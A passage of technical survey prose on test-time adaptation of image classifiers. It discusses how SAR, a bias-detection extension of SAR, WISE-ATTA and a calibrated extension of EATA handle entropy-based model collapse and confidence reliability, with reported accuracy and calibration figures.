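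SAR adapts the network on images whose predictions have low entropy, but it restores the original parameters when a moving average of the entropy becomes too small. It does this because a network that assigns every image to one class also produces predictions with almost no entropy. For the ViT on images sorted by class, this reset raised accuracy from 19.7% to 49.1% on snow and from 22.1% to 48.3% on frost.

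Before that point, a falling average entropy doesn't show whether adaptation is succeeding or failing. Press and colleagues found that clusters tightened in over 98% of cases both while accuracy was rising and while it was falling, so predictions can keep getting more confident even as accuracy drops. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a warning sign inside the network. They average the features of many images and classify the result. A balanced network should be unsure about this mixture, so a confident prediction reveals a bias towards one class. Under severe corruption, this bias grew rapidly early in adaptation, as the network was collapsing. Their extension of SAR discourages both this bias and features that duplicate each other.

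The same problem affects decisions about when to ask a person for labels. *WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) counts the low-entropy predictions in each batch and requests a label when the count is high compared with recent batches, on the assumption that confidence correlates with correctness. But a collapsed network would have the highest possible count. The image chosen for labeling is the one whose class probabilities differ most from those of a slowly updated copy of the network. Entropy isn't used for this choice because it can't show whether a prediction has settled or is still changing.

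Adaptation doesn't have to make confidence less reliable. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) extends EATA by separating uncertainty due to the model from uncertainty due to the image, and by training for consistent predictions. On corrupted images, the method raised accuracy from 39.8% to 65.9% and lowered ECE from 7.5% to 3.3%. A low ECE doesn't determine a and b for a particular threshold, so anyone who wants to accept the adapted network's low-entropy predictions has to measure a and b again after adaptation.
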